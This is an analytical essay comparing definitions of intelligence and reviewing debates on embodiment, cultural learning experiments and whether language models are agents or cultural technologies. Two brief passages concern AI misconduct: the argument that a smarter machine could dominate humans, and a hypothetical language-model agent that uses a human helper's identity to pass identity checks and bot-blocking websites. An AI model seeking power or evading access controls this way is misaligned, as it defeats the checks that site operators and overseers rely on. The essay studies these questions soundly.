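Chollet's 2017 essay combined the arguments about body, surroundings and culture to attack the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would design better AI systems at an ever faster rate. He compared improving only an agent's brain to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he explains that this fails because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

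Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage for MIRI. Chollet had accused believers in an intelligence explosion of picturing a "brain in jar" that could become arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation. Yudkowsky replied that he knew of no major technical writer, himself included, who claimed that problem-solving can happen apart from an environment. He is right about both definitions, which measure intelligence by what an agent achieves in an environment. But such a definition can still be used to attribute to the agent what the environment supplied, so his reply answers only part of the objection.

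Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks exist but disputes their size. He guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, without new physics or biology experiments, their field might advance 50 times faster. That is roughly the speedup if 2% of the work still took as long as before. If 20% did, the field would advance only about five times faster. Chollet's argument requires a share closer to 20%, and he can't establish that just by showing that bottlenecks exist.

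#### The octopus

Chollet doubted that a new human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days. His reason was that human brains have built-in expectations about hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head.

Nobody has tried this, and Yudkowsky points out that built-in expectations need not be permanent. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 73%, or like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also gives 73% but changes with each new toss. After 1,000 more tosses of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, the rule's forecast would fall to about 13%.

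People can learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, and Yudkowsky expects that they could also learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console, even if the human brain could never adjust to an octopus's body directly. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that human intelligence is specialised for being human, although the operator would still be using human hands on controls that someone had designed for them. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, an online discussion of Chollet's essay, mentions more direct evidence. Experiments on monkeys suggest that gene therapy can add new colours to their vision after their brains have developed, and that their brains use them.

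#### Children without human company

Chollet also cited feral children, though he admitted that the evidence was scarce. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild become "effectively animals" and can't acquire language when they return to civilisation. The commenter thought this contradicted the octopus argument, since a brain that depends so heavily on upbringing can't have much built into it. But a brain could control limbs in a fixed way and still need human contact to learn to speak. A more serious problem with the evidence is that a child who grows up without people lacks care as well as teaching.

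Yudkowsky accepts that children need human company but denies that this limits what a designer could build. He compares this to the need for light. The visual part of the brain doesn't develop well in a child who sees nothing, yet the child's surroundings don't necessarily contain all the information the brain needs in order to see. The brain could evolve to rely on light because light had always been there. If children had spent their early years in darkness 10% of the time, Yudkowsky thinks a substitute could have evolved, such as a retina that sends simple imaginary shapes to the brain.

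Human children have always grown up among people too, so selection didn't favour storing in their genes what other people reliably supplied. Its absence from the genes therefore isn't evidence that it couldn't be stored there. Even where evolution has failed, engineers might still succeed, just as people build cars although no animal evolved wheels for limbs.

This is Yudkowsky's best reply. It shows that we can't infer the limits of machines directly from how children develop. But building in the missing knowledge may still be hard, and Chollet is still right that a person who does well owes much of that success to being brought up by other people.

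#### The Moon and civilisation

Yudkowsky's example of people on the Moon is less convincing. He uses it to show that humans solve a more general problem than octopuses do, which is fair as a comparison between species. But the astronauts travelled in a rocket that thousands of other people had built, and breathed air brought from Earth. The example fits equally well with Chollet's view that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves".

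Chollet thought that most human problem-solving ability lies in this larger system. He described a gifted person 10,000 years ago, who would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Yudkowsky replied with a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated on an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributed the result to how slowly people exchange ideas by talking. That may explain why a crowd is bad at choosing a move together, but the match is weak evidence about knowledge that builds up over generations, because Kasparov had learned from earlier players' games.

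Yudkowsky concedes that even the most talented person couldn't reinvent Go strategy alone and then beat a professional of the lowest rank, though the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play better than any human. He and Chollet agree about much of how people depend on each other. They disagree mainly about whether machines must depend on others in the same way, and no definition of intelligence can settle that. Chollet's essay does support the charge that the definitions credit the agent alone for achievements that depend on others, at least when the agent is a person.

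### Cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals

The philosopher Magnus Vinding blames much of the confusion on the word "intelligence". His *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* disputes the claim that intelligence is people's only advantage over lions. He argues that a competent head on a body without arms or legs could only regret the tools it lacked. He attributes people's advantage to upright walking, vocal cords, skilful hands and a brain that can acquire culture, which together let them develop better tools over time. In his view, cognitive abilities are one part of this set, and the ability to achieve goals depends on all of it.

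This distinction matters to a common argument about AI, which seems strong only if "intelligence" changes meaning partway through. The argument is that people dominate other animals because people are more intelligent, and a machine could be more intelligent than people, so it could dominate them in the same way. If "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals, the claim about animals is true but explains almost nothing, and the claim about machines assumes that they would have factories, allies and whatever else achieving goals requires. If "intelligence" means cognitive ability, the claim about machines is more plausible, but the claim about animals leaves out the role of hands and culture.

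Yudkowsky could repair the argument by adding that enough cognitive ability lets an agent obtain everything else. He suggests that a machine able to design proteins to order could build its own biology and would no longer need most of what the human economy produces. He may be right, but that is a claim about biology and engineering, and it doesn't follow from defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals.

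Υ is closer to a measure of cognitive ability than Legg and Hutter's wording suggests. It puts every agent in the same environments, so no agent scores higher for owning better tools. Vinding's objection applies more strongly to Yudkowsky's measure because real agents start with very different advantages, which is why that measure has to divide by resources.

#### What chimpanzees lack

Yudkowsky answers several of Chollet's points by saying that they are also true of chimpanzees, yet humans are much smarter. Vinding disputes this use of the comparison in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020). He accepts that people beat chimps at a wide range of cognitive tasks, though he says that chimps have better working memory and can win at some video games. But early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn science and mathematics as people do now, and they had neither. He attributes the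 largest differences in knowledge and technology, those between early and modern humans, to culture.

Both are partly right, because a brain and a culture each make the other more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chimp scores 1 alone and 2 with everything human culture can offer it, while a human scores 3 alone and 100 with culture. Having a human brain instead of a chimp's then adds 98 points with culture and 2 without it. Culture adds 97 points for the human and 1 for the chimp. There is therefore no good way to say what share of the 100 belongs to the brain.

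#### Intelligence and techne

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance by using technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved considerably. In their terms, a test of what people can achieve with their usual tools and education measures techne, and calling the result intelligence credits the individual with what the tools and education supplied.

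They also argue that techne varies more between people than intelligence does, so machines would probably take a long time to overtake human techne. Vinding makes a similar argument from chess ratings. A beginner is rated about 300, Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, and estimates for the best possible player are around 3,600. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

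Yudkowsky, by contrast, describes all humans as one tiny dot in the space of possible minds. He argues that people must share nearly all their complex mental machinery. If an ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour those genes.

These views are compatible if one distinguishes intelligence from techne. Carlsen and a beginner have brains of the same basic design, but Carlsen also has years of practice and other players' discoveries to draw on. They could therefore differ little in intelligence, compared with the range of possible minds, but enormously in their techne at chess. Machines can still cross a wide human range quickly, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go in three days.

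### Whether intelligence needs a body

Brooks wanted to base AI research on mobile robots. Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for that purpose. He argued that operating systems and databases are also real environments, and that experiments on software agents cost less and need less expertise.

Ma and Narayanan's broader 2026 argument distinguishes embodiment from grounding. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, while grounding gives symbols meaning by tying them consistently to something outside the symbols. A robot might ground the word "full" in the weight of a cup, and a software agent might ground it in the error it gets when a disk has no room to save a file.

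They define intelligence as four abilities and consider each in turn. They think an agent can learn to predict text from statistics alone, without grounding. But to be motivated, an agent must treat some states as better than others, and they hold that this ranking has to come from outside the symbols. To understand causes, an agent must act and observe the results. To learn from experience, it needs both this feedback and the ranking. A digital environment can provide all of this if it behaves consistently, so they conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

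The conclusion about bodies is better supported than the one about grounding. If the four abilities are sufficient for intelligence and an agent without a body can have them, then a body isn't necessary. But grounding might not be necessary either, because other abilities might also be sufficient and some of those might not need it. Ma and Narayanan try to address this by pointing out that prediction alone would not satisfy any of the five established definitions they examined, but that doesn't rule out every combination of ungrounded abilities.

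The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has defended the opposite view, that reason depends on the regulation of a living body. In *The Strange Order of Things* (2018), he stresses the "homeostatic imperative", a living thing's need to keep its internal condition within survivable limits. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is a very difficult goal in a complicated and changing world, but that a digital agent could have an equally difficult one. This answer is enough under Legg and Hutter's definition, because their agent seeks whatever its environment rewards, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only living things have goals of their own.

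The practical case for bodies is stronger. Chess and mathematics have long been easier for computers than grasping an object, and some of what people know about the physical world is hard to put into words. Ma and Narayanan reply that machine-learning systems have learned physical concepts such as gravity from images and video alone. But they concede that learning this way is extremely inefficient, and that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. A body could therefore matter a great deal under measures that count experience or computing, as Chollet's and Yudkowsky's do, even if an agent could eventually manage without one.

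They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, which now seems to grant too much to the argument for embodiment. GPT-6 Astra has no body, yet it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting in them and observing the results. Legg and Hutter's framework already provides this kind of grounding through observations and rewards. The debate over embodiment therefore supports only the objection that their definition doesn't mention the body, and an agent that deals only with software has no obvious need for one.

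Such an agent may still need people. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language-model agent that tries to earn money online by selling code fixes and small programs. A human helper transfers money, completes identity checks and gets past websites that block bots. The helper only follows instructions, so all the ideas are the agent's own. But the agent uses the helper's hands and legal identity, and it depends on customers, payment systems and an internet that people built.

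## Experiments and historical evidence on social learning

Chollet and Vinding argue that people succeed mostly because of what other people have worked out. Testing this claim requires separating a learner's own ability from what he learned from others, and the two are mixed in everyday life. Psychologists have tried to separate them by giving apes and small children the same tasks, and by having strangers work on a problem in turn, each passing it to the next. There is also rougher historical evidence from people who lost access to knowledge they needed to survive.

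### Apes and small children

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstration of how to get a reward out of a tube. On the physical tests, the children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68% and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests, the children averaged about 74% and the apes about 35%.

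Herrmann and colleagues proposed the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which then give a child access to what the group knows. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that they saw no support in their results for the idea that people are more intelligent than apes in every way. If that idea were right, the children should have led on both kinds of test.

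The comparison has weaknesses. The demonstrators were human, which may have helped the children, and the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average. Older children would do much better on the physical tests, but it would be hard to separate the effects of growing up from those of teaching. The tests may also be too coarse to compare very different minds, since ravens did about as well on them as great apes.

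The children's advantage in social learning might come partly from their slow physical development. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses Kliesch's proposal that human babies attend to other people because they can't move around. A young chimpanzee can explore alone, while a human baby spends months watching the people who look after it.

Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which released a better reward. The solver had to slide a door, then press a button to slide it further, then turn a dial to slide it further still. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage and four others had reached the middle one. After 53 hours, only two capuchins had got as far as the middle stage. The 35 children, aged three and four, had only two and a half hours,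 but in five of their eight groups at least two children finished the puzzle.

The children told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won. The researchers saw almost nothing like this in the other animals. The children who received the most help got furthest, but this is only a correlation, and a quick child may attract more help.

Children don't always build on each other's work. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* describes an experiment in which children between four and a half and six built towers as tall as they could. Some saw only the finished towers of the two children before them, and they did no better than children who worked alone. The children in Dean's study could watch and talk to each other, which may explain the difference.

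### A tournament of learning strategies

Copying is useful only if someone else has found something worth copying. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell et al., 2010) reports a competition held to find out when copying helps. The competition offered €10,000 for the best strategy in a computer simulation and received 104 entries.

The simulated world worked like a slot machine with 100 arms. Each arm was a behaviour with its own payoff, and most payoffs were small. Any payoff could change from one round to the next. In each round, an agent chose one of three moves:

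- Innovate revealed a behaviour the agent didn't know, chosen at random, and its exact payoff.
- Observe revealed a behaviour that another agent was using at that moment, but sometimes the wrong one, and with an imprecise payoff.
- Exploit used a behaviour the agent already knew. Only this move earned anything.

In each round, every agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying. When an agent died, the offspring of another agent replaced it and normally inherited its parent's strategy. Agents with high average earnings were more likely to reproduce. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of 10,000 rounds. The entries first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together.

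Most earlier theory predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would do best. The organisers were surprised that the most successful strategies learned almost entirely through Observe, even though Innovate carried no extra penalty and made no mistakes. They also found that more than half of all Observe moves in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour.

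Copying won because the other agents had already filtered the behaviours. An agent playing Exploit normally uses the best behaviour it knows. If the average payoff is 1, Innovate yields a behaviour worth 1 on average. With the tournament's distribution of payoffs, the better of two random behaviours is worth 1.5 on average and the best of five about 2.3, so copying an agent that knows five behaviours is worth more than twice as much as innovating. When the organisers removed this filter, copying did badly.

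The winning strategy, written by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, also took account of how old its information was. It estimated what a known behaviour would now earn as

**expected payoff = w(1 − p)^i + m(1 − (1 − p)^i)**

Here *w* is the payoff the agent remembers from *i* rounds ago, *p* is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any one round, and *m* is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. If *w* is 10, *m* is 2 and *p* is 0.1, the estimate falls to 6.7 after five rounds and 3.0 after twenty. So the winner had a small world model, since it could roughly predict each behaviour's payoff, but the model contained nothing about why a behaviour had that payoff.

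The winner's success also depended on its competitors. Rendell et al. filled populations with a single strategy and found that the better a strategy had done in the tournament, the less its agents tended to earn when they had only each other to copy. They call the heavy copiers' effect parasitic. When they rewrote the winner so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last of the ten finalists.

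A measure like Υ might rank the tournament's winner below strategies that it drove out of the simulation. The winner would score highly in a world full of innovators but poorly in one where nobody else is doing anything, and few computable environments contain other agents worth copying.

Agents in this tournament could not improve a behaviour, so we can learn little from it about cumulative culture, in which knowledge grows beyond what any individual could invent. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, ran another tournament with 51 entries and a new move, Refine, which raised the payoff of a known behaviour by one step. About ten refinements could make a behaviour worth more than the best unrefined one, and any agent that copied it got the improvements too.

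Copying was still worthwhile, but refining generally was not, because the refiner gave up a round's payoff and others could then copy the result. The statistical link between refining and a low score was weak, at about one and a half times its standard error. The pattern over time is more informative. Strategies that refined only under certain conditions did best while behaviours were still improving, and simple copiers did best once behaviours were highly refined. Miu and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why cumulative culture is rare in nature while copying is common.

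### A wheel that got faster

The tournament's agents were programs, so researchers could not ask them what they understood. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment on people that tests more directly whether success requires a world model. They asked 140 students in Lille to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible settings.

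The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia, or resistance to turning, and on the position of its centre of mass. Placing the weights close to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, so the wheel spins up more easily. The wheel also gets a better start if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side. These aims conflict, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia.

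Each student had five attempts and belonged to a chain of five students who never met. Each student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and the speeds they produced. After their attempts, each student took a test that showed ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster.

In the 14 chains that passed on only settings, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would reach about 154, so the chains made roughly 70% of the possible improvement in four steps. Test scores didn't rise. The first students averaged 4.6 out of 10 and the last averaged 4.5. Guessing would give an average of 3.3.

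In another 14 chains, each student also wrote down a theory of the wheel for the next student. This made no clear difference to the wheels' speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both the moment of inertia and the centre of mass, while 18 received one that was irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about inertia mostly tried balanced wheels. They understood inertia better than students with no theory, but understood the centre of mass worse, presumably because they saw few wheels that could teach them about it.

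The experiment is good evidence that someone can do very well at a task without an accurate model of it, if others have already done most of the searching. It does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the theorem concerns agents that are good at many long-term goals and the students had only one goal. When tested on using what they knew for a slightly different purpose, the students did little better than guessing.

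The students in the chains also had some understanding to begin with. They tended to put the centre of mass in the middle or upper right of the wheel, which are sensible places, so they weren't searching at random.

### The dispute over what the students understood

François Osiurak's group in Lyon doubted the test. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that students in Lille could answer that there was no difference between two wheels, and that this answer was always wrong. Students who expected all three answers to be equally common would choose it about a third of the time. That would lower everybody's score and make a small rise harder to detect, though it wouldn't by itself turn a rising line into a flat one.

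The Lyon group rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that answer, and added a control group that never used the wheel. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) report that understanding now rose along the chains as the wheels got faster. They conclude that technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical things behave, is important for improving technology and for learning about it from others. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports a later experiment in which participants received incomplete or degraded information from their predecessors. The system still improved, understanding rose again, and the solutions grew more alike. Copying imperfect information should have made the solutions less alike, so their convergence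 is some evidence that participants were reconstructing what was missing.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the task in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). Wheel speeds rose again, but scores on the original test rose only slightly and were unrelated to how fast a person's wheel was. However, when the researchers graded the participants' written theories from 0 to 4, the grades rose by about 0.4 with each of the first four people in a chain, and people with better theories built faster wheels.

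Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but then had to compare them. The criticism is fair, but their own measure also has a problem, because every participant after the first had read a predecessor's theory and might have inherited a good theory in the same way as a good wheel.

None of these experiments can show whether understanding makes the wheels improve, because people who build better wheels may learn more from watching them. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex therefore varied how much there was to understand in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning*. They put 900 people into chains of five and gave them one of three versions of the task. Some people adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four unexplained sliders that had the same payoffs as the wheel. The rest moved sliders whose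 payoffs the researchers had shuffled at random, so that reasoning could not predict a good setting.

The experiment had two versions. In the first, participants had to make the wheel fast. Most began with balanced settings, which happen to do well on a real wheel, so participants whose payoffs came from a real wheel had a head start. The second version removed this advantage by making one weight twice as heavy as the others and changing the goal to the slowest wheel that still rolled. Participants could earn up to 40 pence per attempt.

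| Version of the task | Gain per person in the chain, fast wheel | Gain per person in the chain, slow wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Visible wheel | 1.2p | 0.7p |
| Sliders with the wheel's payoffs | 1.6p | 1.0p |
| Sliders with shuffled payoffs | 1.3p | 1.0p |

Earnings rose along the chains even when there was nothing to understand, because people kept settings that had done well by luck. This shows that a technology can improve without anyone having a model of how it works. People still have to recognise a better result and keep it, but that takes very little intelligence.

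People using sliders with the wheel's payoffs, which had a pattern they could find, earned more per attempt than people using sliders with shuffled payoffs, by about 11 pence in the first version and about 4 pence in the second. Saral and colleagues say that causal reasoning speeds up early improvement. In the second version, the pattern's advantage arose mainly in the first three generations, and later participants gained less because the best settings were close to ones where the wheel wouldn't roll. But over the whole chain, the gain per person was not reliably larger with the pattern than without it. Seeing the wheel didn't help, so people apparently used general reasoning about causes rather than a special understanding of physical objects.

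### Where understanding matters more

The wheel problem, with only four weights, is simple. In *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd, one of Derex's co-authors, told Scientific American about an earlier experiment with virtual totem poles. To build them, people first had to make tools for making other tools. The more complicated the task, the more people gained from learning from others.

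Real technology shows a similar pattern. *Cultural evolution*, a commentary in *Current Biology*, discusses interviews with Hadza hunters in Tanzania, who make effective bows without fully understanding how they work. Full understanding is difficult because a change that makes the arrow faster can also make the bow vibrate more, and the combined effect is hard to foresee.

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, makes the same argument about manioc, a root that can contain dangerous amounts of cyanide. People in the Amazon remove the poison through a long series of steps learned from their elders, though they can't explain what each step does. A clever cook who dropped a seemingly pointless step might be slowly poisoned but notice no ill effects for years, so trusting tradition works better here than relying on one's own incomplete model.

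*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* replies that copying without understanding works only while conditions stay the same. If the usual materials run out, someone who knows why each step matters can adapt, unlike someone who merely copies. This agrees with Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent able to adapt to enough changes must have learned a causal model. The wheel experiments didn't test whether understanding helps people adapt, because the track and the goal stayed the same throughout each chain.

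Copying well may also require reasoning. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study in which people made and improved baskets, argues that someone who finds a simple object can work out how to make it by reasoning about causes, though this becomes harder as objects get more complex. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others* reports a brain-scanning study in which areas involved in technical reasoning were active when people watched others make tools or teach toolmaking. This suggests that learning from others and reasoning alone are less separate than the wheel dispute implies, though it doesn't prove that learning by watching would fail without those areas.

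### Explorers without local knowledge

Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) uses stranded explorers as a natural experiment. In 1845 Sir John Franklin led an expedition of 129 men in two ships to look for a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and every man died. Inuit had lived in the region for centuries by hunting seals, building snow houses and wearing fur. Franklin's men had the same kind of brains, good equipment and more than a year to think, but they didn't work out these techniques for themselves. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and returned home.

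Another of Henrich's cases shows what happens when people copy only part of a method. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food on their way back across Australia. They began to eat nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate, but apparently didn't prepare it in the way that makes it safe. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills grew weaker while eating plenty of it, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

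These cases are not controlled experiments. Henrich selected them because they illustrate his argument. Franklin's men also suffered from disease, and there was probably too little local game to feed them all. The Inuit's ancestors took longer than two winters to solve the problem. But the explorers were intelligent adults raised among people, so these cases avoid the main difficulty with evidence from feral children. They show that an adult's general ability, even with a European education, may be a poor substitute for local knowledge when time is short.

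### Lost tools and small populations

Knowledge can also disappear. According to Henrich, an epidemic among the Inuit of north-west Greenland in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors did without these very useful things for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skills.

Henrich's most disputed case is Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its population of perhaps 4,000 used only about two dozen kinds of tools, far fewer than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones at older Tasmanian sites, but not at those of the last 3,000 years or so. Henrich argued in 2004 that there were too few Tasmanians to maintain difficult skills.

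In his model, everyone tries to learn a skill from the best person in the population. Most learners do worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or insight, and a larger population has more of these. The average skill changes in each generation by

**change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)**

Here *N* is the number of people who learn from each other, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the teacher, and β is how much copies vary. If we invent values of 7 for α and 1 for β, a population of about 616 maintains the skill at a steady level. A population of 300 loses 0.7 units of skill each generation, and one of 3,000 gains 1.6. For an easier skill with an α of 4, about 31 people are enough to maintain it. A shrinking or isolated population should therefore lose its most difficult skills and keep its simple ones.

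Michelle Kline and Boyd found some support for this in 2010, when they compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But the relationship is loose, since Tikopia, with 1,500 people, had 22 kinds, more than the Trobriand Islands had with 8,000. Better tools might also allow a population to grow, which would produce the same pattern.

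Krist Vaesen and three colleagues (2016) rejected the whole argument in "Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity". They objected that models like Henrich's only work if people learn from the most skilled person available, whereas children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents. They also pointed out that most studies of hunter-gatherers find no link between population size and tools. The risk of food running out is a better predictor of how many tools a group has and how complex they are.

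Other critics question whether the Tasmanians lost much. Some of the tools they lacked may have appeared on the mainland only after the sea had cut them off. They may also have given up fishing because seals and shellfish provided more food for less work, and the anthropologist Dwight Read has argued that their tools suited their needs. Henrich, Boyd, Derex and others replied to Vaesen that the relevant number is how many people share ideas, not how many live in a territory. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since archaeologists can rarely measure that number for people who lived thousands of years ago.

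An experiment can at least rule out that better tools cause larger groups. In 2013 Derex and colleagues assigned 366 men to groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to draw a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net on a computer. Players could then learn from others in their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills. A review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, adds that cumulative culture is also more likely in groups whose members are only partially connected.

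So group size can matter, at least over an hour or so in a laboratory, but it remains doubtful whether it explains Tasmania. That dispute has little bearing on Franklin's men, because their case depends only on how much local knowledge existed, not on how many people it took to create it.

### Whether learning from culture is general intelligence

The last student in a chain of students in Lille built a nearly ideal wheel, mostly thanks to the four strangers before him. Under a definition that scores results, he is better at the task than the first student, although he understands it no better. Critics can fairly say that such a score credits him with what he inherited through culture. The problem of how to count resources under Yudkowsky's definition arises here for real people.

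Defenders of the definitions can answer that the ability to use culture is itself intelligence. The apes in Herrmann's study saw the same demonstrations as the children but mostly failed to learn from them, so the difference lay in the learners. This is a good argument against the view that culture alone explains human success, but it doesn't show that finding solutions and adopting them are the same ability.

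*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* suggests that people can learn and pass on a strategy that they rarely discover themselves. In its game, players moved through a network of rewards, and the best strategy was to accept losses early to reach much larger gains later. Only one of 600 people in all-human groups discovered it, and four others learned it from that person. A learning program found it in under five minutes, after a great many practice rounds. When people could watch the program, the strategy spread, and in 9 of 15 groups human players kept using it in every generation after the program was removed.

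Most of these people could use the strategy, but almost none could find it themselves. Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, counts rewards in full whether someone found the strategy or copied it, while Chollet's formula would give a lower score to someone who copied it.

It is also unclear whether the ability to learn from others is general. In Herrmann's version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis, it is a set of specialised social skills. Judith Burkart, Carel van Schaik and others use the same name for a broader claim, that animals with more chances to learn from others evolve to be better at solving problems on their own too. Forss, Willems and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (2016) by comparing Sumatran orangutans in zoos with Bornean ones, which are more solitary in the wild. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, as the broader claim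 predicts.

Two species can differ in many ways besides sociability. The Sumatrans were also more cautious and gentler with the apparatus, which may have helped them. Buskell (2017), in *Domains of generality*, adds that Burkart's group describes general intelligence in several ways that aren't equivalent, so whether culture explains it may depend on which description they mean.

If social learning made people better at every kind of learning, it should raise their scores in a great many of the environments Υ covers. If it mainly made them better at watching, copying and teaching, Υ would not measure much of what separated the children from the apes in these experiments, because it gives little weight to skill with other agents.

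## What AI systems trained on human knowledge show

A language model learns from a large part of what people have written down, far more than the few settings and occasional short theory that each student in the wheel experiments inherited from a stranger. Language models have no bodies or bodily needs, yet the best ones now do expert work in many fields. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that proved that a version of the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of Linux.

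This is strong evidence against the claim that intelligence requires a human-like body. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that intelligence could only have arisen in a world with bodies, because people with bodies wrote the text the models learned from. A model can learn from their descriptions some of what they learned by lifting, cooking and falling over. An agent can therefore do without a body if others have reported what they learned through theirs.

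The same systems support the critics' case on social learning. Every model with such broad abilities began by learning from an enormous record of human culture, and a definition that scores the finished model counts what the model learned from that record as its own intelligence.

### Agents or libraries

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it is a mistake to view the models primarily as agents. They see the models as a technology that lets people use information others have accumulated, and compare them to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, which hardly anyone would think of scoring for intelligence.

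Shalizi (2025), a statistician and one of the article's four authors, argues that an idea can pass from one mind to another only through something outside both, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. A cultural technology, such as printing, changes how this happens. He concludes that language models are less like minds than "a new form of information retrieval". Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, add that people who expect the models to develop into agents with motives of their own are putting them in the wrong category.

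One can reply that, in Legg and Hutter's framework, a library has no policy because it never chooses an action. A language model that answers one question for a reader is much like a library. But software can also feed the same model observations, carry out the actions it picks and let it continue for days. The combined system then has a policy, which one can in principle score. GPT-6 Astra was part of such a system when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC games. The system doesn't need its own motives, because Legg and Hutter's agent takes its goal from the environment.

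Farrell and colleagues could answer that a bureaucracy also takes in reports and issues decisions, but Υ could in principle score a bureaucracy too. Their view works better as an account of where the models' abilities came from than as a reason not to measure them. If models only retrieved what people had already recorded, they should not produce results missing from that record, and by late 2026 there was good evidence on whether they do.

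### Learning without human examples

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known system that learned without human examples. The first AlphaGo studied a large collection of human games before it practised against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2017, began with random moves.

AlphaGo Zero has a network that suggests moves for a position and estimates who will win. A search uses this output to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the side that won. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, after 40 days of training, beat a stronger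 version called AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

Genewein and colleagues compare this kind of training to cultural evolution, because the program's design stays the same while each generation's games train the next. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky similarly writes that human civilisation "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play", since people didn't learn from aliens. He sees no sharp line between Go and general reasoning, and asks why a machine that surpassed all human knowledge of Go couldn't do the same for scientific method.

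Go has exact rules, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and every game has a clear winner. A scientist has to discover the rules, and an experiment may take a year and leave the answer in doubt. These differences make success in Go weak evidence that a machine could teach itself science without human texts, though they don't prove that it couldn't.

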